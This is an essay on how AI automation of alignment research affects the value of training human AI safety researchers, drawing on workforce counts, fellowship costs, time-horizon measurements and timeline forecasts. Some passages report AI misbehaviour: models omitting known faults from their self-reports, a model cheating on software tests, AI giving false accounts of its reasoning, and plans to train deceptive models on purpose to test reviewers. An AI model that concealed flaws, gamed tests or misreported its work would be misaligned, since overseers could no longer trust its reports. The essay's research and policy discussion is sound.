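# How AI-automated research changes the value of growing the human AI safety workforce

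## The AI safety workforce and the research tasks AI may take over

AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its technical side includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. Its non-technical side covers policy, governance and advocacy. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Part of that growth came from field-building, which means recruiting, training, placing and supporting people who work on AI safety.

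Growing the AI safety workforce makes obvious sense while people do the research, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Suppose a funder can pay to train ten more alignment researchers. MATS, a nonprofit that runs a leading research fellowship, gives each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, so three months for ten fellows would cost $390,000 before housing, meals, travel and staff. The ten would then need jobs and years of salary. AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, may soon do much of the work those ten would have done. The funder has to decide whether to pay for the training anyway and, if so, which ten people to train.

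### One project from start to finish

The value of growing the human AI safety workforce depends a good deal on which research tasks AI takes over. The project that follows is invented, but it starts from a real complaint. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025, found glaring problems in its work that it had not flagged, though it identified a problem at once when they asked about it directly. The article also gives a possible cause from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, who thinks that training by reward discourages a model from pointing out faults in its own output because it loses reward when it does.

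A researcher reads this and decides to find out whether the model can detect faults that it leaves out of its reports. She picks this question over many others because people will soon rely on such reports, and because Greenblatt's explanation gives her something to look for. Choosing the question takes research judgement, and careful work later can't make up for a poor choice.

Specifying the experiment also takes judgement. She has to define "can detect" as something she can count. She chooses 400 programming tasks with hidden tests, which show her which of the model's programs fail. The model writes each program and a short report on it, and she then asks it directly whether the program has a fault. She asks the same question about the programs that pass, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would seem to detect every fault.

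Someone then has to write software that feeds the tasks to the model, runs the tests, stores the answers and marks whether each report mentions a fault. Someone also has to run the software, restart whatever crashes, and turn the output into tables and plots. All of this is execution, which means carrying out research that is already specified.

Interpreting the results also takes judgement. Suppose the model fails 100 of the 400 tasks. Its reports mention a fault in 20 of those cases, but it says yes in 70 when she asks directly whether there is one. This gap would suggest concealment only if the model rarely said yes about programs that pass. If it also says yes about 180 of the 300 passing programs, then 70 of its 250 yes answers are right. That is 28%, compared with the 25% she would get by picking programs at random, so the answers carry almost no information and give little evidence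 of concealment. Even with far fewer false alarms, her question may have led the model to check its program again and find the fault only then. To distinguish this from concealment, she needs another run in which the model rereads its program before it writes the report.

Checking means establishing whether a piece of research is correct and supports its conclusions. A colleague reads a sample of the transcripts, compares them with the automatic marks, looks for hidden tests that reject correct programs, and reruns the analysis. This work is dull but matters a great deal, because a bug in the marking software could produce the whole gap between 20 and 70.

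Transformer reports that current frontier models can write the code, run the experiment and plot the results, given a description and some human supervision. That covers almost all of the execution in this example. But the researcher produced the description by choosing and specifying her question, and the supervision includes much of the interpreting and checking. AI is also starting to be used beyond execution, as Anthropic has built agents that attempt to design evaluations and run open-ended investigations of new models, though with many limitations.

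### How many people do this work

The 80,000 Hours figure for 2025 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, counting two half-time people as one. His figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed organisations, looked at their websites and estimated the staff of each. For broad institutes, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. The totals are therefore rough, and they are probably too low because they leave out academics who do the same research without calling it AI safety or belonging to a safety organisation.

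Company staff are the hardest to count. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many safety staff they had, and they declined to say. She turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, which ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted broadly, including security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who earn rewards for reporting flaws. Three of the companies called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risk.

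McAleese had put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. Most of the difference between 40 and 119 probably comes from whom each count includes, though some will be from growth in the months between the counts. Adding the two totals would count some people twice.

A rough estimate of the field's size is enough for the funder. Ten recruits who stayed would add between one and two percent to the technical workforce of 2025, whereas they would be a negligible addition to a field of tens of thousands.

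### The usual way in, and who pays

Newcomers typically start with a course. BlueDot Impact, which 80,000 Hours describes as the best-known provider, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Those who want to do technical work may go on to a bootcamp such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. The *Programs Directory* kept by vivekstills describes it as a course of about five weeks in London for people who can already program, covering how neural networks work, how to study their internals and how to evaluate them. ARENA pays for travel, accommodation and meals.

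The next stage is a research fellowship, a funded programme, often about three months long, in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor. One example is MATS, whose mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People who want to work in policy have their own fellowships. Fellows may then get a junior post at a company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Many people skip or repeat a stage, and the fellowship stage has become crowded, with an estimated 2,000 research fellows in training during 2026.

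Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and the largest funder of AI safety work. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of a fellowship placement with that team. Training has to compete with research for this money. AI companies also pay, through junior staff salaries and, increasingly, their own fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

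### What one more person adds

The marginal value of a recruit is the value of the extra safety work that gets done because one more person joins. It is usually less than the value of the recruit's own work, since some of that work would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot, which has taught nearly 1,000 people who now have full-time AI safety jobs. Many of them would have ended up in such jobs without the courses. If the courses deserve credit for a tenth of each career, BlueDot has in effect added about 100 careers. The tenth is an assumption, and a twentieth would give about 50.

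A recruit also adds only the difference between their work and what the next-best applicant would have done in the same job. 80,000 Hours thinks this difference is often large in AI safety, where a job can draw hundreds of applicants and still go unfilled because so few have what the employer needs. If so, a very good recruit is worth a lot and an average one may be worth close to nothing, even before considering the effects of AI automation.

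To bring it in, write V(*n*, *a*) for the value of all the safety research that gets done with *n* people and an amount *a* of AI labour. One more person is then worth

V(*n* + 1, *a*) − V(*n*, *a*).

If this difference shrinks as *a* grows, AI is a substitute for that person and replaces some or all of what they would have contributed. If the difference widens, AI is a complement and makes that person more productive.

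The same machine can complement workers or substitute for them. Suppose a bakery has two bakers who each spend half the day kneading and make 60 loaves a day, so a third baker would add 60. The owner then buys a kneading machine, and each baker can make 120. If the shop can bake and sell any number of loaves, a third baker now adds 120, and the machine is a complement. If the oven can bake only 240 loaves a day, two bakers already fill it, so a third adds nothing and the machine is a substitute. In both cases, the machine replaces anyone who can only knead.

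A doubling in the pace of research from AI doesn't settle whether to hire, because output can double whether or not another researcher would add much. The decision depends on what limits further output. In alignment research, the limit could be computing power or the time of the few senior people who can tell whether a result is sound. It could also be a shortage of questions worth asking, in which case a recruit who supplies good ones would be worth more than before.

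### How much AI can do, and by when

The standard measure of AI labour is the time horizon, popularised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A 50% time horizon of 12 hours means that the model would succeed on about half of attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though the model may need far less time.

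METR's estimates have risen fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. By the summer, the measurement had largely stopped working. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more.

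METR's researchers have since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The software for the invented project above would plausibly take a person less than a week. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which is close to what the researcher did when she specified her experiment. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

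Even for execution, the time horizon may overstate what the models can do. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to score, as Lee points out, whereas people at work often have to figure out what needs doing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on actual research work are much shorter than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing.

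This disagreement affects timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as automating most research. Two people can give different years without disagreeing if they have different levels in mind. In November 2026 METR also reported on AI development inside Anthropic, and found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Many forecasters moved their dates to earlier years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research and development in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows the work down.

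A funder who believes him has perhaps two years in which ten new researchers can do the work researchers do now, while one who believes Naam has longer. Mowshowitz warns against plans that work in only one of these cases. Graduates of a training programme may arrive after machines have taken over the work, but a funder who cancels the programme may find in 2029 that the field still needed them.

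## 2014 to 2024: plans to automate alignment research, and whom safety teams hired

Long before AI could do research, people worried about its risks had to choose between researching those risks themselves and recruiting others to do so later. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when each kind of work is most valuable. An existential risk threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and AI was one of his main examples. The later debate about automation depends largely on the reasons he gave for acting early and for acting late.

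### Reasons to work early and reasons to wait

The main reason to wait is that people understand distant problems poorly. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then finds that AI was not the largest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by starting later. In the essay, which the Global Priorities Project first published, Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. One reason he gave, the closest the essay comes to discussing automation, was that people might build tools that make the work easier.

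Other kinds of work are worth more early. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more wasted effort, and training someone at the start of their career is useful for longer. Recruiting can grow exponentially because recruits recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of later work. He expected the growth to level off once the field had reached the people easiest to interest, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. He also suggested, less confidently, that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

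Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and recruiting, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He cited a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, putting it 25 to 35 years away. He still wanted some early research, to find out which risks were real and to win academic respect. A commenter on the essay also favored early research, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

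The case for recruiting depends heavily on those 25 years. A field that grows by 20% a year is about 95 times as large after 25 years but only about twice as large after four. Someone who expects human-level AI in four years should therefore expect much less from recruiting than Ord did. They also have less reason to delay research, because the systems they worry about are nearly here and easier to study. The prospect of automated research adds a new reason to delay, since AI may later finish in a day a project that now takes a person a year. But that can't justify putting off the research needed to make those AI systems trustworthy.

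### Building researchers instead of recruiting them

In March 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, used his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose another way to get more labour. He suggested that the field stop trying to solve alignment once and for all and instead build a "minimal viable product", the start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. This would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet.

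Leike's reason was that his team had more projects than researchers to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by buying computing power. Later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast, Filan remarked that this was like recruiting AI in the way the field recruits people. Leike agreed, and added that AI scales much faster because you only have to buy more chips.

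By then OpenAI had made the proposal a company project. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team's goal, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort. Leike told Filan that this was probably the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

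The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and have it work out how to align a better version of itself, which would then do the same. To check whether the system was trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people evaluate AI's work and would search models for signs of bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to see whether its methods caught them. Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would work and to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it.

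This plan needed few people. The team had about 20 members, and Leike thought it would probably never exceed 100 in the four years, because the growth would come from millions of "virtual people". OpenAI still wanted to hire, and appealed to machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, so technical skill mattered more to this team than experience in safety.

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. Such high figures make sense if people's time is what limits the research. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, each person's output rises by a factor of

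1 / (1 − *f*).

Automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. At 99%, AI strongly complements a researcher who can do the remaining 1%, making her a hundred times as productive, but someone whose skills all lie in the automated part has nothing left to add. Leike expected that people would still have to follow the AI's work at a high level, but thought this might take very different skills from those his team had.

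He was clearer about which tasks AI would take over first. He expected the wider industry to automate writing and running machine learning experiments anyway, because that work is much the same whether the aim is to make AI safer or more capable. His team would concentrate on automating decisions about which research directions to pursue and what to try next, which are mostly a matter of research judgement. In 2023 all of this was some way off. The team had tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

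*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes one of two early objections, a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers must solve alignment before they can safely build the AI that is supposed to solve it. The plan can avoid this problem only if aligning an automated researcher is easier than aligning the more general and powerful systems that come later. Leike thought it was. He wanted to give the system small, self-contained tasks that would not require it to pursue long-term goals of its own.

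The other objection is that an AI that can do alignment research can also make AI more capable. Leike had raised this in 2022, and he told Filan that alignment would still gain more because it had far fewer people. Whether he was right depends on how a company divides its AI labour. Suppose it has 20 alignment researchers and 400 people making AI more capable. If it gives 1,000 AI workers to each group, alignment labour grows 51-fold and the other group's labour only 3.5-fold. If it divides them in proportion to existing staff, both groups' labour grows by the same factor. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* predicts that product incentives would push companies to use such tools to speed up everything.

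The 20% pledge mattered because computing power determines how many AI workers a team can run. The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In 2026, researchers ran experiments with agents much like the ones he had described.

### How much research AI could do in a few months

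In 2023 an Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much alignment research AI could do shortly before it became dangerous. The estimate is for a scenario in which a cautious group of developers is a few months ahead of its rivals. The group improves its AI until any further advance would carry a serious risk of AI takeover, then stops and puts all its effort into alignment research until its rivals catch up.

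Suppose that the group has trained a language model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. On the same chips, copies of the model could together write about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) every second. Suppose also that each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and that 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. Ten copies working side by side then write 500 tokens a second, which is equal to five seconds of human work. They also run 24 hours a day instead of eight, so in a month they do 15 months of one person's work.

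The estimate put the number of such AI researchers at 15,000. This seems too low, because its own assumptions give about 40,000 (20 million divided by 500). The estimate includes the longer working day in the speed but not in the total. Even 15,000 AI researchers would do as much in those 15 months as the 300 technical safety researchers whom McAleese counted for 2022 would do in about 60 years, and the group would get this much work for every month of its lead. With a thousand times as much computing power for training and a four-month training run, the number of AI researchers rises to 1.5 million.

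These numbers are very shaky. The employee admitted to more or less making up the figure of 100 tokens, and if the true figure is 1,000, the estimated workforce shrinks to a tenth. The calculation also assumes AI can replace a whole researcher, but it would do some tasks far better than others. By the formula above, even a small share of work that only people can do would hold back the rest. Supervision could easily be that share. If people have to check the AI researchers' work to keep them honest, a few people working much more slowly will limit how much thousands of AI researchers can get done.

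The prospect is frightening even if the numbers are right, because AI would probably become good at improving AI at about the same time as it became good at alignment research. Once it could more than triple the speed of alignment research, superintelligence might be only months or a few years away. Nobody knows whether the useful abilities would arrive before the dangerous ones, and anyone who stole the model would immediately erase the group's lead. The developers would also have to recognise when to stop, and then do so despite strong commercial reasons to continue. The employee therefore thought an agreed slowdown would be much safer than a rush to automate.

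This affects which people are worth training. If AI became good at every part of alignment research, it could quickly make earlier technical work obsolete, but it could not so quickly replace agreements between companies and governments, which rest on precedents people set beforehand. Technical researchers would still be useful for dividing the problem into well-defined pieces for AI to work on later, and essential if useful AI help came too late. A funder who accepted all this in 2023 would have kept training technical researchers but moved some money towards governance and information security.

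### Whether people can recognise a good answer

All these plans assume that people can tell good alignment research from bad. Leike thought that judging an idea is easier than having one, so a model could suggest a hundred ideas, or a million, and people could pick the best. Readers challenged this assumption as soon as he shared his proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. One commenter pointed out that selecting for proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects for ones that fool the reviewer. A reviewer who can't solve the problem herself may have no way to tell a good proposal from one that fools her.

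Another commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical in which, of all the texts of a certain length, 2<sup>200</sup> are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer and 2<sup>100</sup> are correct. Even if every correct proposal looks promising, only one promising proposal in 2<sup>100</sup> is correct. Producing more proposals and keeping those that look best won't help, because they all look good already, so reviewers need some other source of evidence to tell which are correct.

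The argument seems to prove too much, since it applies equally to proposals people write, and human research isn't worthless. A defender replied that people can examine the reasoning that led them to an idea and show it to others, whereas an AI could more easily give a false account of how it reached its answer. This is a real difference, but it makes the argument depend on how honest the AI is and how closely reviewers can examine its work, so it doesn't show that reviewing is hopeless.

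The commenters also disagreed about how alignment compares with other fields. In mathematics, people can often check a proof that they could never have found. Checking is harder in cryptography. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, and nobody has yet proved AES secure. Alignment probably lies between the two, and some parts of it are much easier to check than others.

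Leike answered that if people can't recognise a good proposal from an AI, they can't recognise one from a colleague either, so relying on human researchers doesn't avoid the problem. In the discussion, he conceded that unaided reviewers would probably not reject every bad proposal, and he hoped AI-assisted reviewers would do better.

Leike told Filan how one could test AI help for reviewers. Researchers plant a flaw in a piece of work and train a model to distinguish the flawed version from the original. They then ask the model for a critique and see how often it mentions the flaw. If it can detect many more flaws than it mentions, it is leaving out things the reviewer needs to know. Filan worried that the training might teach the model to find only what looks like a flaw to people. Leike took this seriously and wanted to deliberately train deceptive models to see whether reviewers with AI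 help would catch them.

If research done by AI is easy to check, a few people can direct a huge amount of it and the field needs few recruits. If checking is hard, the number of people who can do it limits the whole effort, and each additional one is very valuable. In 2022, AI had produced hardly any alignment research, so nobody could settle the question by trying to check it.

### Whom safety teams wanted in 2024

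Safety teams still had to hire people, and MATS wanted to train the kinds of people they would hire. In the winter and spring of 2024 it held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. It published the findings that May in a report by yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username).

The report sorts safety workers into three types. Connectors think up new research agendas and link theory to experiments. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run one experiment after another, learn from each and quickly choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators who make other people more productive. Many experienced researchers fit more than one type. The priorities differed between organisations:

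| Where people would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had long backlogs of experiments that experienced Iterators could clear. A small organisation usually exists to pursue the ideas of one Connector, who has little use for a second. As it approaches 20 people, it needs managers, so Amplifiers become more important. Universities also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies did. One contributor to the report wrote in the comments that many of the people MATS spoke to asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two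 Connectors.

Iterators were also fairly easy to find and train. Someone with proven technical ability could become useful after six months or more of extra study, whereas Connectors needed long immersion in the field and often produced little along the way. MATS decided to favour Iterators in selection while trying not to screen out Amplifiers, and to put less weight on what Connectors produced during the programme.

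The findings describe what existing employers wanted, which may not be what the field needed. One reader said that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. In the LessWrong discussion of the MATS report, *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a critic objected that newcomers would mistake a list of job openings for a list of what would solve alignment. MATS replied that it had meant only to describe the jobs and funding available. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, disputed the account of the jobs too, writing that the team's most important opening was for managers.

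Automation seems to have played no part in the study. The main text doesn't mention AI taking over research tasks, and the interviewees made conflicting predictions about future needs. Employers most wanted Iterators, whose work involved the most execution, even though Leike had expected the industry to automate execution first. This preference made sense because GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes, could not have completed the backlog of work that a good Iterator could.

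yams and colleagues also expected Iterators to develop research judgement by running many experiments and discussing them with others. Someone hired in 2024 could therefore have moved on to choosing questions by the time AI took over the routine work. A person who starts once AI already runs most of the experiments can't count on learning in the same way.

MATS's emphasis soon changed. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" of field-building, and MATS also interviewed employers again for a follow-up study. In the 2024 report, MATS had warned that its ranking applied only to that moment. It had also said that people usually take years to develop the skills to contribute, and that a ten-week programme did best to choose applicants who already had most of those skills. A complete beginner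 who began training in 2024 as an Iterator was therefore preparing for a job that AI might be doing by the time they were ready.

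## 2025: how long it takes to train a researcher, set against forecasts of automation

By early 2025, some people who recruit students into AI safety had begun to plan for this risk. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, an advice post by a group organiser, starts from the claim that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs. If people still control AI by then, AI will do the alignment research. On this view, field-building has a deadline, because anyone who finishes training after that point will be too late to contribute much to the research.

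Two forecasters persuaded the organiser that the deadline might be close. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for long-range AI forecasts, had estimated in November 2023 that this level of automation was 13 years away. In January 2025 she wrote that AI was improving at tasks that take experts several hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was 2027.

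The post therefore advised groups to concentrate on people who could do something useful within two or three years. That meant prioritising graduate students with relevant skills and running selective programmes rather than large events. Technically able students who would need more than three years could turn to governance, where there is less existing work to catch up on. The organiser still wanted groups to find successors and document how they operated, since timelines might turn out longer and a group that has shut down is hard to restart.

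A commenter replied that undergraduates will often look more promising than graduate students over a two-year window, because people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work. The commenter gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since a young field has little to catch up on and doctoral students usually have to spend most of their time on a thesis. If so, a person's degree doesn't tell us much about how soon they can be useful. Another commenter regretted much of the time they spent starting a university club, because their own direct work had achieved more than their recruiting.

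### The chance of finishing in time

The training lag is the time between a person's first serious contact with AI safety and their first useful work in it. The post listed Kokotajlo's probabilities for each year as of early 2025, which can be used to calculate how much value is lost when the lag is long.

| Year | Chance that automation arrives that year | Chance that it has not arrived by the end of the year |
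|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19% | 81% |
| 2026 | 19% | 62% |
| 2027 | 12% | 50% |
| 2028 | 6% | 44% |
| 2029 | 6% | 38% |
| 2030 | 4% | 34% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 2% a year | 24% (at the end of 2035) |

Write S(*y*) for the chance in the last column. Someone who starts in January 2025 and trains for *L* years finishes before automation with probability S(2024 + *L*). She then works a full year in each later year that ends without automation, so her expected number of full working years to the end of 2035 is

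S(2025 + *L*) + S(2026 + *L*) + … + S(2035).

For someone who starts in January 2027, assuming that 2026 ends without automation, each chance has to be divided by 0.62, the probability that 2026 ends that way.

| Training needed | Chance of finishing in time, starting January 2025 | Expected full working years to 2035 | Chance of finishing in time, starting January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 81% | 3.7 | 81% |
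| 3 years | 50% | 2.6 | 61% |
| 6 years | 34% | 1.4 | 48% |

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. The recruit who needs three years of training has a 56% chance of working less than a full year before automation. Three-quarters of her expected 2.6 years of work come from the 24% chance that automation arrives after 2035, so the value of training her depends mostly on automation being slow.

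With Kokotajlo's probabilities, automation cuts every recruit's working time by well over half, but slow trainees lose only a somewhat larger share than fast ones. Without automation, the three recruits would work 10, 8 and 5 years by the end of 2035, so the slowest would do half as much as the fastest. With automation, she does 38% as much.

Long training looks safer for someone starting in 2027 because Kokotajlo put so much probability on the first two years. But the calculation only removes the years that have passed and doesn't account for how capable AI became during them.

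### What the calculation leaves out

People often do useful work before they finish training. A doctoral student who does good safety research from the end of her second year has a lag of two years, even if her degree takes six. If she started in January 2025, she had a 62% chance of reaching that point before automation and a 34% chance of finishing her degree before it.

The calculation also treats automation as happening all at once. If AI automates the execution of research first, a recruit who can only execute may lose most of her value years before AI can do 99% of remote jobs, while one with good research judgement becomes more productive.

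What newcomers need to learn also changes during their training. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest measurements suggest, it grows tenfold in a year. A curriculum designed in January around what AI can't do may be out of date by December.

Some years also matter more than others. Suppose only the last full year before automation counts, when AI is strong enough to help a great deal but people still matter. A recruit who starts in January 2025 has a 62% chance of finishing training by then if she needs one year, 44% if she needs three and 32% if she needs six. The slowest recruit is then worth about half as much as the fastest, compared with 38% as much when every year counts equally.

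### How long training takes in practice

The programmes last weeks or months, and MATS estimated in 2024 that a technically able newcomer would need six months or more. A strong programmer could plausibly take a year to get from a first course to first useful work, including applications and the waits between programmes. A doctorate in the United States typically takes five or six years.

A member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds much of this training argues for continuing to recruit. She says many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She thinks short timelines are mainly a reason not to run programmes for much younger people, such as high school students. Her job lets her see many careers, but a funder hears most about the people who succeed. If three out of ten newcomers do useful work within a year and the other seven never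 do, those who succeed typically do so quickly, but the return on training all ten is still modest.

The career histories she has collected also show that the lag depends on when one starts counting. The founder of one AI evaluation organisation received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and began safety research in 2022. Another person had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp before he helped teach it, and the teaching led to an internship at Redwood Research. But he had been thinking about human-level AI since high school and had picked up practical skills in college.

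Students face this choice partway through a degree. In *college life with short agi timelines*, a Harvard student describes designing a special major that freed hundreds of hours for AI safety. The student would probably have left by the third year but needed the degree to stay in the United States. About ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave over three years because they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Three had dropped out at the University of Chicago, according to *lessons from a year of university ai safety field building*. The Chicago organiser thinks that those who stay should plan for AGI being at least five years away, because student groups can achieve most in that case. The organiser also admits to finding short timelines much less likely than most other organisers do, and suspects this is why the argument is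 appealing.

### How the forecasts have moved since

Kokotajlo's dates moved later, then earlier again. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. By then his median forecast for this had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

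In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

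In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a threshold close to the university post's 99% of remote jobs, will arrive before 2028.

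On this view, someone who begins a year of training in January 2027 probably won't finish before AI can replace the researchers at a leading company. Under the 2025 probabilities, the same person had an 81% chance of finishing in time, though those probabilities were for a somewhat broader kind of automation. Only people who can be useful within months seem very likely to be ready in time.

It is hard to judge how much weight the new forecast deserves. Lifland and colleagues published it in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. They inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Lifland had begun 2026 with a median forecast of 2035 for AI better than top experts at virtually everything. Surprises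 this large are a reason both to take the evidence seriously and to avoid staking a career on the most recent forecast.

Their methods also give different dates. Simple extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. In the typical matching run, AI already has the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. This assumption matters more to a recruit than the exact date, because she would hope to contribute judgement once AI does the execution.

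Mowshowitz reacted more cautiously. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, and thought many people were changing their forecast dates because they had ignored what the companies had already said. Well-informed people were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

Naam gives figures that support the slow view. At an 80% success rate, AI completes real tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and, after his adjustments, about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolation from METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. That gap is about five doublings, so if the task length for real work doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark figure in about 20 months, a short delay for someone choosing a career.

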